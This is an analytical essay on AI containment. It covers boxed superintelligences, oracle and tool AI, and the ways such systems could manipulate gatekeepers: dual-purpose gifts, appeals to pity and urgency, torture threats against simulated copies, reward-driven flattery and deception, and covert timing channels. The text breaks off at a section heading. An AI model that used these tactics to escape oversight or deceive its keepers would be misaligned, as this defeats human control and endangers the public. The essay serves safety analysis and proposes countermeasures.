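*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) puts humanity in the position of a boxed AI. Stars across the galaxy begin to flicker, one each second, timed so that only observers on Earth see the regular beat. Humanity, which has an average IQ of 140 and many Einsteins, reads the flickers as binary digits. After about six weeks it has 4,194,304 of them, forming a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. That is half a megabyte, roughly the size of one compressed photograph. The next grid arrives ten years later.

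By the third grid, physicists have a good theory of how objects move in the universe in the pictures. Millennia later, they recognise creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word for "rock". People conclude that they live in a simulation on the creatures' computer, and that the creatures are not very bright. The humans pretend to be stupid too, persuade the creatures to give them internet access, and take over. In this story, the humans represent the boxed AI and the creatures represent its builders.

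Yudkowsky argued that people greatly underestimate how much a mind could learn from a little evidence. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but thirty well-chosen bits could in principle single out one possibility in a billion, and four typed characters contain more than thirty bits.

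The bits have to be relevant to the question, however. If trusting and suspicious keepers are equally likely to show the AI a film of a falling rock, the film gives it no evidence about which kind it has, however long it thinks. Readers argued about this in the comments on the story. One listed what the film might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air and, from the camera's red, green and blue channels, the colours its makers see. Another replied that all of this fits a wide range of psychologies and would be little help in manipulating any of them. The second reader's argument is stronger, and the plot supports it. Yudkowsky's humans need three pictures to work out the physics but thousands of years of pictures to work out the psychology, and they persuade nobody until the aliens teach them to signal back.

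They also have far more time than Vinge's prisoner. Half a billion years of human history pass in three alien days, a ratio of about 60 billion to one. The humans take half an hour of alien time, or some 3.5 million of their own years, to learn the aliens' psychology and win internet access. A reader may therefore accept that so much thought would be dangerous without accepting the story's claim that three frames are enough evidence.

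titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, attacked the claim about the apple in 2023. Two falling apples accelerate downwards together and not towards each other, which on the face of it counts against the idea that masses attract. If they weigh a tenth of a kilogram each and hang half a metre apart, their mutual attraction is under three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's own figure is ten times smaller, but no webcam could detect either.) Many other theories fit the frames equally well, for instance that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. titotal illustrated the essay with a picture of an apple and one of some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics, made by programs that contain no law of gravitation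 at all.

This is a strong reply to the claim that an AI would *know* the laws of physics after a few frames. Yudkowsky had said only that the AI would be considering the right theory, which is easier to defend but would be much less useful to a boxed AI than knowing the laws. titotal conceded that no real AI would have so little data, but held that some deductions need the right experiment, however intelligent the reasoner is.

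There is now some evidence on this point from AI models. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, agreed with Yudkowsky that general relativity did not come from a large amount of data, but argued that language models lack the ability to invent such an explanation. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report on attempts to test this, described a model trained only on text from before 1900. Given the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into independent pulses, but it failed at most of what its maker hoped for. A model trained on simulated planets produced a different wrong law of gravity for each solar system. The same report covers an AI that overturned an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, so a general inability to produce new ideas does not explain these failures.

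Machines do better when they can experiment. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from a British research funding agency, put an AI system into five virtual worlds with laws unlike Earth's and let it work them out by trial and error. The results varied between worlds and models, but success had risen sharply over six months. A boxed AI that converses can also experiment, by observing how people react to each answer. Its keepers would gain more by limiting the number of exchanges than by hiding physical evidence such as a falling apple. If they trained it on human writing, they have already given it much of what the humans in Yudkowsky's story took millennia to infer.

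### A present that works

Near the end of the story, the humans send orders to alien laboratories and find what Yudkowsky calls an "unsuspecting schmuck" to mix vials that arrive by post. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better ones. This happens after the escape, but a boxed oracle could try something similar through its questioners. If they asked for a drug or an industrial process, it could supply one that did what they wanted and also served a purpose of its own.

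The reader of such an answer only has to believe that the design works, which it does. But the AI must know the science well enough to make one design serve two purposes, and must also know which tests the reader will run.

Testing protects against some gifts better than others. If a drug harms one patient in a thousand, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 95% chance of including at least one such case. For a harm that strikes one patient in 100,000, the chance is 3%. If the drug is harmful only when combined with a second product that the AI has not yet proposed, the trial cannot detect the harm. The vials work this way, since the laboratories and the person who mixes their products each see one harmless step. An office that read all of the AI's answers together would be more likely to notice the danger than any number of careful recipients who each read one.

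Even a gift with no hidden function can serve the AI's aims by earning trust, just as a swindler earns a victim's trust by letting them win the first bet. A cure for a disease is excellent evidence that the AI understands medicine but almost no evidence of goodwill, because an AI that wished people well and one that wanted them off their guard would both hand it over.

The argument is weakest for the most ambitious gifts. Machines that assemble themselves from posted vials have to work the first time, even though their designer has never tested the theory behind them. One of Yudkowsky's readers remarked that an AI would be rash not to test its hypotheses. The humans in the story at least read the aliens' physics papers first. A boxed AI would depend on its questioners for test results, although they might supply them willingly. People whose first two drug candidates had failed would naturally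 report the failures in detail and ask for a third. Modest gifts avoid this problem, because advice that only influences a ministry to choose one good vaccine over another contains no mechanism that could fail.

### Pity and urgency

An AI could also argue that its keepers are doing wrong. *That Alien Message* puts the reader on the prisoners' side for ten pages, and several people wrote afterwards that they had not expected the ending. Tuxedage, who won two of his five role-play games as the AI, thought authors who can make people sympathise with their characters would be much better at the game.

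One version of the appeal is that confinement harms the AI itself. To make it well, the AI has to know what its gatekeeper already believes about minds and cruelty. The appeal works only if the gatekeeper believes that the AI has experiences, that life in the box is bad for it, and that only release would put this right. The first belief is hard to test by conversation, since a system with no experiences could write the same plea. The last is the weakest. Public health authorities quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, and they owe those people decent conditions and no more delay than necessary, but not immediate release. Still, the plea could be true, in which case it would not be manipulation, and a gatekeeper who has learned to ignore all such pleas would ignore it too.

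In the other version, the AI argues that delay kills. About 60 million people die each year, and an AI that could save many of them might describe each day of further checks as a massacre. This argument works only if the gatekeeper believes both that the AI can save these people and that it must be free to do so. An oracle can provide a cure through the answer channel, so it has to explain why the cure requires release, perhaps by pointing out how slowly people act on its answers.

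Even if the gatekeeper grants all this, there is a stronger case for waiting than the appeal suggests. Suppose that a released AI would end all death at once, unless it turned out to be hostile and killed everyone. About 60 million people would then die during a year of extra checking. But with more than eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of disaster by one percentage point would save over 80 million on average, without counting later generations. If the AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the delay. This assumes that the checks reduce the risk, and the argument from delay is much harder to answer if the gatekeeper has no idea what to do with the extra year.

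### A million copies of the gatekeeper

Stuart Armstrong, later a co-author of the 2012 paper on oracle AI, described a stranger approach in February 2010, in a short post called *The AI in a box boxes you*. After failing to persuade its gatekeeper, Dave, to let it out, the AI says that unless he does, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him. Each will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and any copy that refuses to release the AI will be tortured for a thousand years of the copy's own time. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box. *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists this among the more speculative means of escape.

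The philosophical part was older. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagined a villain in a fortress on the Moon who is about to destroy the Earth. A Philosophy Defense Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, with exactly the same experiences, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate, and so should surrender.

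Elga reached this conclusion through a thought experiment in which researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, then duplicate a sleeping man called Al whatever the result. On waking, Al should put the chance of heads at 10%, and learning that he is Al should not change this. Elga also argues, in a disputed step, that the chance should stay at 10% if Al learns that either he is Al and the coin fell heads, or he is the duplicate and it fell tails. Al can meet all three conditions only by giving a 5% chance each to being Al or the duplicate with heads, and 45% each with tails. He should therefore put his chance of being the duplicate at 50%.

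To defend the disputed step, Elga supposed that the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. He argued that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin. But someone already confident of being Al would take waking as a sign of heads, so the step may assume what it should prove. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objected that principles of this kind confuse uncertainty with risk. A gambler who knows that a coin is fair faces a risk of one half, but a person with no idea which of two people he is may have no basis for assigning any probability.

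If Elga is right, the rule extends to any number of copies. With N copies and one original, all indistinguishable, Dave should give equal credence to each of the N + 1 positions, so his chance of being a copy is N/(N + 1). That chance is 50% with one copy and 90% with nine. With three million copies, he has about one chance in three million of being the original.

Making millions of copies adds less to the threat than it seems to. If Dave cares only about himself and there is one copy, refusing means an expected 500 years of torture for him, and no number of copies can raise that above 1,000. If he cares about the copies as people, their total suffering grows with each one the AI adds, but then the AI is simply holding them hostage, and the threat doesn't require Dave to doubt whether he is a copy himself.

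To make the copies, the AI must know all of Dave's memories and sensations, but it has met him only through a text screen. It could instead invent people with different memories who also could not tell they were in a simulation. But Elga's principle applies only to people in the same possible world whose experiences are indistinguishable, so Dave could not use it to set the odds that he is one of them.

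Dave must also believe that the copies exist, and the AI's typed claim gives him little reason to. Elga avoided this problem by stipulating that the Defense Force never misleads anyone, and Armstrong asked readers to consider an AI known to be trustworthy. Without that assumption, Dave's chance of being a copy is q × N/(N + 1), where q is his credence that the AI has done what it says and N is the number of copies it claims. If q is 1%, that chance stays below 1% however large N is. Some philosophers prefer a rule that favours possible worlds with more people in one's own situation. Under that rule, a claim of three million copies raises the chance to more than 99.99%, so anyone could manipulate a gatekeeper who reasons this way by claiming enough copies.

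Yudkowsky replied that he always presses the reset button in situations like this, and so will never find himself in one. A threat is worth making only if it might change what the victim does. If Dave will certainly refuse, the AI gains nothing by threatening him and risks being erased. An AI that can copy Dave perfectly can also predict that he will refuse. But the reply works only if Dave really would refuse, and resolving to refuse is not enough to ensure that. One reader asked what would happen if the AI had first committed itself to threatening everybody regardless of their policies. Another thought the right rule was obviously to ignore blackmail and accept mutually beneficial trades, but admitted that he could not derive it from any finished decision theory. Ignoring blackmail also doesn't cover an AI that promises the copies bliss for releasing it, since that is an offer rather than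 a threat.

The off switch is a more practical answer. If Dave is a copy, his switch does nothing, but the original Dave reasons exactly as he does and will use a real one. Suppose that takes a minute. To torture three million copies for a thousand years each in that minute, the AI would need to run the equivalent of 1.6 quadrillion human minds, nearly 200,000 times the population of the Earth. At Vinge's speed of a million to one, each copy would suffer for just under two years before the power went off. That is still horrible, and the AI could add that it will resume the torture if it ever escapes by another route. But Dave has also learned that the AI is willing to torture millions of people to get its way, which is a very strong reason to keep it in the box.

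### What a swindler could manage

It would take superhuman ability to infer a keeper's character from a few pictures, invent a cure that conceals a second function, or run millions of conscious copies of a gatekeeper. A human swindler can do none of this, but he seldom needs to, because he already knows what people are like. He can find a courier for a parcel by offering money and a plausible story, as Yudkowsky's humans do, but he couldn't create the contents of the vials.

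A swindler routinely appeals to pity and urgency. Tuxedage relied on emotion and on research into his opponent, and he had no cure to offer outside the game. A swindler could also make Armstrong's threat without being able to carry it out, since typing that the copies exist takes no computing power. The threat would work on a gatekeeper who accepted the arithmetic and did not ask for evidence.

An AI might therefore become dangerous to some gatekeepers long before it could carry out its promises or threats. A gatekeeper can guard against a bluff by insisting on seeing a promised cure before discussing release, or by asking a colleague who has not been part of the conversation. Neither precaution would expose a cure that worked but also had a second purpose.

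## 2008 to 2014: whether an answering machine would have a reason to manipulate

Vinge gave his prisoner a reason to get out, and the rules of the box games gave one to the people who played the AI. A machine that only answers questions might have no such reason, in which case its persuasiveness would hardly matter. Between 2008 and 2014, critics of the oracle argued that the way a machine searched for answers, or the way people rewarded it, could give it a motive to manipulate them. The best-known reply was that ordinary software searches for answers without trying to trick anybody.

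### Telling someone the time

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, an August 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people who reinvented the idea of an oracle AI usually began by saying that it would just answer questions, so it would need no goals and nobody would have to make it Friendly. He thought this intuition came from how answering feels. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't notice wanting anything. But you were willing to answer, you had bought a watch, and as a baby you had learned to turn your head. Because you don't notice these things, it seems that a mind could answer questions without having any purposes.

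A "goal" can be just a kind of result that a process reliably reaches, as a chess program's calculations tend to end in checkmate, or it can be a preference about the outside world, which a system could advance by influencing people. A chess program can have a very strong tendency to win without any tendency to distract its opponent. To show that an oracle would have the motive the six-premise argument requires, a critic has to explain how a process aimed at good answers would come to favour particular reactions from its readers.

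### Four routes to a motive

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the most general explanation. According to the abstract of *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), goal-seeking systems will have drives to improve themselves, prevent harm to themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He presented the argument at a 2008 conference, and in the published text, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he used a chess robot as his example because it seems so harmless. His later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might take resources from others. A system in a secure box could attempt only trade and manipulation directly.

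The argument applies to an oracle that is rewarded for accuracy. More computing power would make its later answers more accurate, so it gains if its advice leads its owners to buy more. It also gains if the world becomes easier to predict. Suppose a bank asks whether a company will fail within a year, and the true chance is 50%. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. An honest forecast of 50% gets a penalty of 0.25. But if the oracle announces a 99% chance of failure, and lenders who read this withdraw their money and make failure 99% likely, the average penalty falls to about 0.01.

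Yudkowsky argued that an oracle needs goals to decide how to think, because it must choose which information to gather, how to interpret it, and which of an enormous number of possible replies to give. He also argued that the pressure towards good answers must be very powerful if the answers are to be superhuman. An oracle asked when a volcano will erupt, for example, can reread old records, run a simulation, or ask people for fresh gas readings from the crater. An alarming request may bring the readings sooner than a polite one.

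Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to the Singularity Institute, raised a related worry in correspondence with Holden Karnofsky, the co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*. Tallinn suggested that anyone who thinks they have designed a safe oracle should ask what it would do with a really hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt, and should be able to explain what prevents harmful side effects while it looks for the answer. His extreme case was a machine that turned the whole planet into computing material. If the oracle cannot get out of its box, however, it can get extra computers only by asking for them.

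This route is weaker than Yudkowsky's wording suggests. Even an extremely powerful search may have only calculations to choose from, and then it has no reason to consider people. The volcano oracle has a reason to alarm its questioners only because its builders let it request data and the data improve a later answer.

A search can also select manipulative answers without having anything like a wish. Suppose a drug cures 60% of the patients who take it. With a truthful leaflet, 70 out of 100 patients take the drug and 42 recover. With a leaflet that falsely states a 95% cure rate, 90 take it and 54 recover. A program that predicts the number of recoveries for each possible leaflet and prints the one with the highest number will print the false one. Nobody instructed it to deceive, and its builders may have wanted to help the patients. The program selects the false leaflet because it treats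 a patient's belief as one more cause of recovery.

The fourth route to manipulation is through the people who give the rewards. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom warned in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) that a system rewarded by people can gain by manipulating them. An engineer might ask an oracle to review a bridge design and then rate the review out of ten. If a full list of the design's faults earns a five and warm praise with one small correction earns a nine, the oracle has a reason to flatter. Flattery is the mildest form of this manipulation, and a more capable system could make the engineer feel indebted to it or recommend a more generous colleague to do the rating.

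Yudkowsky used AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as a mathematical example of the same problem. AIXI chooses actions to maximise the reward signal it expects to receive. Yudkowsky reported that after discussions with the institute, Hutter recognised that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its reward button. Although a boxed system could not take the button by force, it could still influence the person holding it.

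Omohundro, on the other hand, predicts in his abstract that almost all systems will protect their measure of success from corruption. The two predictions concern different goals. A chess system that aims to win games has a reason to keep its count of wins accurate, since a false count would lead it to play badly, while one that aims only for a high count has a reason to falsify it. Builders who reward good answers would want the first kind, but might not be able to tell from a system's answers which kind they had.

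### Google Maps as a model

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. One of his three main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. LessWrong's reference entry *Tool AI* credits him with coining the term "tool AI".

His example was Google Maps. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The software is far better than its user at planning routes, but it has "no reason to try to 'trick'" the user, because it is not trying to maximise anything in the world.

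Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action. A tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. Since neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise the quantity, Karnofsky thought it was a category error to say that the tool wants something. He also thought programmers could usually separate the calculation from the action, as existing software did. IBM's Watson, for instance, had competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could equally well list its candidate answers and their scores.

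He distinguished this tool from the oracles that the institute's supporters discussed. Some of those were hostile minds that people hoped to control by keeping them in a box. Others had carefully designed goals that made them want to help. A tool had no wishes, good or bad. It might misunderstand a question and rank a poor option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate manipulation.

Karnofsky complained that his opponents had assumed the point in dispute. Omohundro's paper defined artificial intelligence as something with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, so a tool fell outside its argument. *Thinking Inside the Box* seemed to him to assume that an oracle was an agent in a box. Yudkowsky's 2008 passage on why answering questions requires goals struck him as vague, and he thought it did not explain why a powerful search could not run like ordinary software.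 Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded that the institute had not written a clear answer to the argument about tools.

In the 2011 correspondence, Karnofsky called a tool enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried most about someone using it to gain control of the world. Tallinn pointed out that the tool could easily be turned into an agent. A simple "master" program could repeatedly ask it which data to send across the internet to achieve some aim, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, and send whatever it recommended. Karnofsky agreed that such a program would probably be easy to write, but thought a sensible owner would not write one. In both cases, a human decision would create the danger, and the tool would still have no motive to manipulate its owner.

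Tallinn also argued that the proposed system was either a narrow program, safe only because it was worse than people at something crucial, such as predicting human beings, or an ordinary oracle that looked safe because Karnofsky was considering only easy uses. Karnofsky replied that any intelligence might be unable to predict people precisely, much as people cannot predict exactly what an insect will do. He was doubting the oracle's insight into people, not its motive to manipulate them. His reply is also only partly reassuring, since advertisers do well without precisely predicting any one customer's behavior.

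### Which explanation to display

Yudkowsky answered the same year with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. Much of it defended the institute, arguing that designing a safe tool would take nearly the same skills as designing a safe agent, and that the field needed specialists who could judge such proposals. He also denied that tool AI was an obvious idea the institute had carelessly overlooked, since Good, Vinge and several leading AI researchers had not proposed it. He disagreed that most software makes suggestions, since computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mixture without asking permission.

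Yudkowsky's more important objection concerned how the tool reports its result. Google Maps can show its answer as a line on a map, but if a user asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein would fold as predicted. After a dozen answers taken on faith, users would demand explanations they could understand. The tool would then need a way to choose among possible explanations, and Yudkowsky argued that every obvious way to score them goes wrong.

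In one example, which he took from a reader called Viliam_Bur, a patient asks the tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will inevitably die soon, and the patient commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

| What the score rewards | An answer that could win |
|---|---|
| Accurate predictions in the explanation | A forecast of death that drives the patient to suicide and so comes true |
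| A good outcome for the patient | A false statement that leads the patient to do what produces that outcome |
| The patient's happiness | Advice that persuades the patient to take drugs |

The middle case repeats the leaflet example. All three scores sound reasonable in English, but Yudkowsky argued that "just make suggestions" does not yet specify a design. A program needs a rule for choosing which suggestion to print, and that rule may give it a reason to prefer one reaction from its reader over another. He did not say that any particular failure was certain.

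Karnofsky responded in the comments with a more precise proposal, using AIXI as an example because its mathematics was explicit. The program would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form, and answer questions about the plan's consequences. It would print and answer using fixed procedures that were not scored on how the user reacted. People would examine the plan, adjust the program until the plans looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means.

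Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could explain an AI's plans to people. AIXI predicts its own sensory inputs by combining a vast number of programs, and nobody knows what the parts of those programs represent, so it is unclear what the procedure should print. Even a readable plan has too many consequences to list, and picking out the important ones requires information about what people care about. He imagined a plan that frees a great deal of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A tool without the information that people value music might not mention the loss. He thought someone could conceivably build a superhuman planner whose thoughts could be translated without any reasoning about what humans understand, but he expected it to be hard.

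Karnofsky answered that software developers had repeatedly solved such problems. Nobody could follow Google Maps by reading a dump of its calculations, but users can understand the route well enough from its display. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple to be a useful comparison, and pointed out that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, had combined 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good ways to see why it recommended a film, and they left the disagreement there.

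Each had identified a real problem for the other. A fixed display gives a program no reason to manipulate, as Karnofsky said, but it may produce something nobody can read. A program that models its reader to explain itself better can produce something readable, but it then chooses its words by their effect on the reader. The danger depends on which effect it selects for. Selecting explanations that help readers predict what the plan will do is much safer than selecting ones that get readers to approve the plan. But even rewarding accuracy can favor the wrong answer if the prediction is about the reader, as the patient's suicide shows.

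A tool with no motive can still mislead people through their own choices. *Tools versus agents*, an essay on the same proposal, imagines a tool whose first suggestion is to kill everyone and whose second is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out the first, while the tool's user would pick the second. But according to the essay, a real list would probably be much longer, begin with many ways to kill or lobotomise everyone, and perhaps contain no good plan at all. The reader can reject the obviously terrible plans and learn something useful about the request from them. Suppose, however, that one high-scoring plan in a thousand is good, and that the reader recognises 99% of the bad ones. About ten bad plans will survive along with the good one, so a plan that the reader finds acceptable will still be bad about ten times in eleven. This can happen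 even if the tool hides nothing, because the reader removes only the plans whose faults they can see.

### Bostrom's oracles and tools

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, discussed both ideas in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book sorts advanced AI systems into oracles, tools, genies (which carry out commands) and sovereigns (which pursue open-ended aims). Bostrom defined a tool as a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour. Because this definition depends on what the builders intended, it leaves open how the system will behave.

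*Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's notes on a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom thought an oracle could be a tool without agency, and that narrow superhuman oracles such as pocket calculators already exist. But he also thought that anyone able to build a good general oracle could probably build another kind of generally capable AI. So even if the oracle had no motive to manipulate people, the next AI its owners built might have one.

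Bostrom's main worry about tool AIs was what a powerful search might find or become. He described an experiment in which an automated search had to design an oscillating circuit without a component that seemed essential. The search succeeded by using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial to pick up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Nobody had told it to use outside signals, but the scoring did not penalize it for doing so. An oracle's surroundings include the people who read its answers, so its search might similarly find solutions that work by influencing them.

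He also argued that a sufficiently sophisticated search would have to plan how it looked for a solution and what resources it used. The tool might then start to behave like an agent, even though its builders had not meant to make one. He thought it could be better in that case to build an agent deliberately, since its builders would at least have considered what its goals should be.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, from the same reading group, objected that only opaque searches, such as those using neural networks, could generate an agent internally. The commenter's example of a transparent method was a modern constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. If you pause one, you can predict its next steps exactly. This was a reasonable defence of many tools in 2014, but it does not cover today's assistants, which are neural networks.

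### When the reader's reaction changes the score

All four routes require the system's score to depend on what happens after someone reads the answer, or on a prediction of what will happen, and the reader's reaction must be able to change that outcome. This condition also explains why Google Maps is such a good example for Karnofsky. A weather forecast doesn't meet it, even though its score arrives later, because reading the forecast doesn't change how much rain falls. But whether the bank's customer fails may depend on who has read the prediction.

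| Design | Can the reader's reaction improve the score? |
|---|---|
| Route planner with fixed data and a fixed display | No |
| Proof finder whose proofs a separate program checks | No |
| Forecaster that its builders test only on past events | No |
| Rain forecaster that gets a separate score for each day | No |
| Forecaster of company failures, scored a year later | Yes, if lenders act on the forecast |
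| Program that chooses a leaflet by predicted recoveries | Yes, through the prediction |
| Oracle that can request data or computers for later answers | Yes, if the later answers count |
| Oracle whose questioners rate its answers | Yes |
| Agent in a box with lasting aims in the outside world | Yes |

The period over which a system is scored matters as much as what the score measures. A rain forecaster scored only on today's forecast gains nothing from a satellite that its owners will launch next year. If its builders instead reward its average accuracy over a decade, a forecast that frightens the owners into buying the satellite may raise that average. Omohundro's argument about resources is therefore strong for systems that accumulate reward over a long time and weak for a system that answers one question and gets its whole reward before anyone acts on the answer.

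A "no" in the table means that the design doesn't reward manipulation. The system could still manipulate people because, as Bostrom worried, a search might produce something its designers had not specified. But a critic who predicts manipulation from a design marked "no" has to explain where the motive came from, since the scoring doesn't create one as it does in the other designs.

Forbidding the system to affect the world does not remove the dependence. *Dreams of Friendliness* considers a rule that gives the AI an infinite penalty for any effect except through its answers. Yudkowsky replied that even a spinning hard drive exerts a tiny gravitational pull on things outside the room, and chaotic physics can magnify such disturbances. Every option would therefore carry the same infinite penalty, so the rule would give the AI no guidance. He admitted that this was a silly version of the idea,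 but said he had really heard it. Even a version that worked would exempt the answers, which are a boxed oracle's only means of manipulating anyone. From 2017 onwards, researchers took up the harder task of making the score itself independent of the reader.

The builders can also let users' reactions shape the answers again without changing the program. Suppose a company makes ten versions of a tool, each with a fixed display and no score for what users do. It tries all ten on customers and keeps the version that most of them come back to. None of the programs chooses its answers by their effect on people, but the company has chosen among the programs by that effect. If one version happened to flatter users or make them slightly more anxious, and this brought them back, the company would end up selling that version.

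## 2010 to 2012: how much an answer can carry

A boxed AI can manipulate people only through what they learn from it, so one obvious precaution is to let them learn less. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered the extreme case and concluded that a perfectly sealed system would be pointless. In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined how far builders could restrict a system's answers while keeping them useful.

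### The leak that makes a box useful

Chalmers wanted builders to create the first human-level AIs inside a simulated world, where they could act freely but could not affect ours. His ideal was a "leakproof singularity", in which machines might design better machines while people watched and nothing got out. He had presented the idea in a talk the year before. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, provide no "red pills" (exits, named after the pill in *The Matrix*), allow no external input, and go slowly.

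Chalmers argued that a simulation could never be completely sealed. People have no reason to run a simulation they learn nothing from, and as soon as they look at it, information passes from its world into theirs and affects what they do. They could also let the simulated machines out by connecting them to the internet or building them bodies, and many of the benefits they hope for depend on doing so. A machine far more intelligent than humans that could talk to them would work out which messages would get it released. Even without talking, a machine that had read enough human writing to understand its observers could behave in whatever way would make them let it out.

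Chalmers's rules restrict what goes into the simulation as well as what comes out, because a machine with less information about people is less able to predict them. He still expected a sufficiently capable machine to find clues in the design of its world. He thought confinement was almost certainly hopeless against such a machine but worthwhile for the first, weaker systems, which people could probably observe for a while without losing control.

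An oracle cannot follow the rule about input, because every question tells it something about the questioner. A question of 100 letters and spaces can carry up to 475 bits into the box, 300 times as much as a reply of "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can carry out. Builders who restrict only the replies still give the oracle plenty of material to learn from about its readers.

### The people around the machine

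*Thinking Inside the Box*, published in *Minds and Machines*, was the fullest analysis of oracles up to that time. It calls for physical barriers in every case but treats them as insufficient. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) likewise claimed only that his own confinement protocol might delay the harm.

They expected the people running an oracle to make mistakes, compete with one another and have ambitions of their own. An advanced oracle could offer these people a world without poverty, war or death, along with any private reward they wanted, so even altruists would be vulnerable. It could also exploit "rivalries, institutional weaknesses and ethical dilemmas" more skilfully than any human.

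Competition between colleagues complicates Sandberg's comparison of a boxed AI with a prisoner whose guards check each other's decisions. Suppose two teams share an oracle, and each fears that the other will be first to publish a discovery based on the oracle's answers. If the oracle truthfully tells one team that the discovery is close, both teams have a reason to skip the next check.

The paper advised asking narrow questions, preferring answers people can check and actions they can undo, and forbidding long open-ended conversations. A good question by these standards is whether a certain alloy will stay solid at 1,500 degrees. An engineer can test the answer in a furnace in an afternoon, and trusting a wrong answer would ruin only one casting.

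A LessWrong reader gave an example of a bad question, which was how to reduce future human deaths the most. In the example, the oracle replies with a sequence of 31 DNA letters to insert into one's own genes. Other readers pointed out that an answer that stopped everyone from having children would satisfy the request, because people who are never born cannot die. The questioner could not tell from the sequence what it would do, and might not be able to reverse the effects after finding out.

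The rule against long conversations limits the AI's chances to experiment on its readers and to influence what they ask next. If the staff write all their questions in advance, the AI's answers cannot affect later questions. But this is an inefficient way to do research, because if the first answer is that the alloy will melt, the next thirty questions about its strength at that temperature are wasted.

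The advice also excludes many of the questions people would most want a superintelligence to answer, such as how to run a country during an epidemic. Mathematics is least affected, and Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, later recommended work on mathematical oracles linked to proof-checking software. However, one of the two speakers in Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* complains that an oracle restricted to checked proofs would be useless for saving the world.

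### Counting the bits

Builders can also restrict the form of the answers. *Thinking Inside the Box* considers an oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and one that gives the probability of "yes" to a few digits. If an oracle can choose among N replies, each reply can carry at most log₂ N bits. Three possible replies allow about 1.6 bits, and a probability with a thousand possible values allows about 10.

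| What the oracle may send | Number of possibilities | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A probability to three figures | About 1,000 | 10 bits |
| A sequence of 31 DNA letters | 4.6 billion billion | 62 bits |
| A hundred three-way answers | About 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 158 bits |
| A page of 3,000 letters and spaces | 27³⁰⁰⁰ | 14,265 bits |

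Three-way answers are a very slow way to send text. Three answers have 27 possible combinations, enough for the alphabet and a space, so a hundred answers can spell 33 characters, the length of "please connect me to the internet". In a two-hour box game, an AI player who types for half the time at 40 words a minute sends about 14,400 characters. Sending that much text in three-way answers would take 43,200 questions, or 90 eight-hour days at one question a minute. The box players' emotional appeals would be very unlikely to work at that speed, especially since the questioners would also have to ask questions whose answers could spell out a message, and notice that they did.

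The limit holds only if the builders count everything the reader can observe. An oracle that can choose which second of a minute to reply in can convey 5.9 bits through timing, nearly four times as much as the three-way answer carries. This is one of Lampson's covert channels, and the builders can close it by releasing every answer after the same delay. An oracle restricted to "yes" and "no" gains a third reply if it may also stay silent. A probability given to 17 figures carries 56 bits, and a reader who wanted only a rough estimate would ignore most of those figures.

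### Steering with almost no bits

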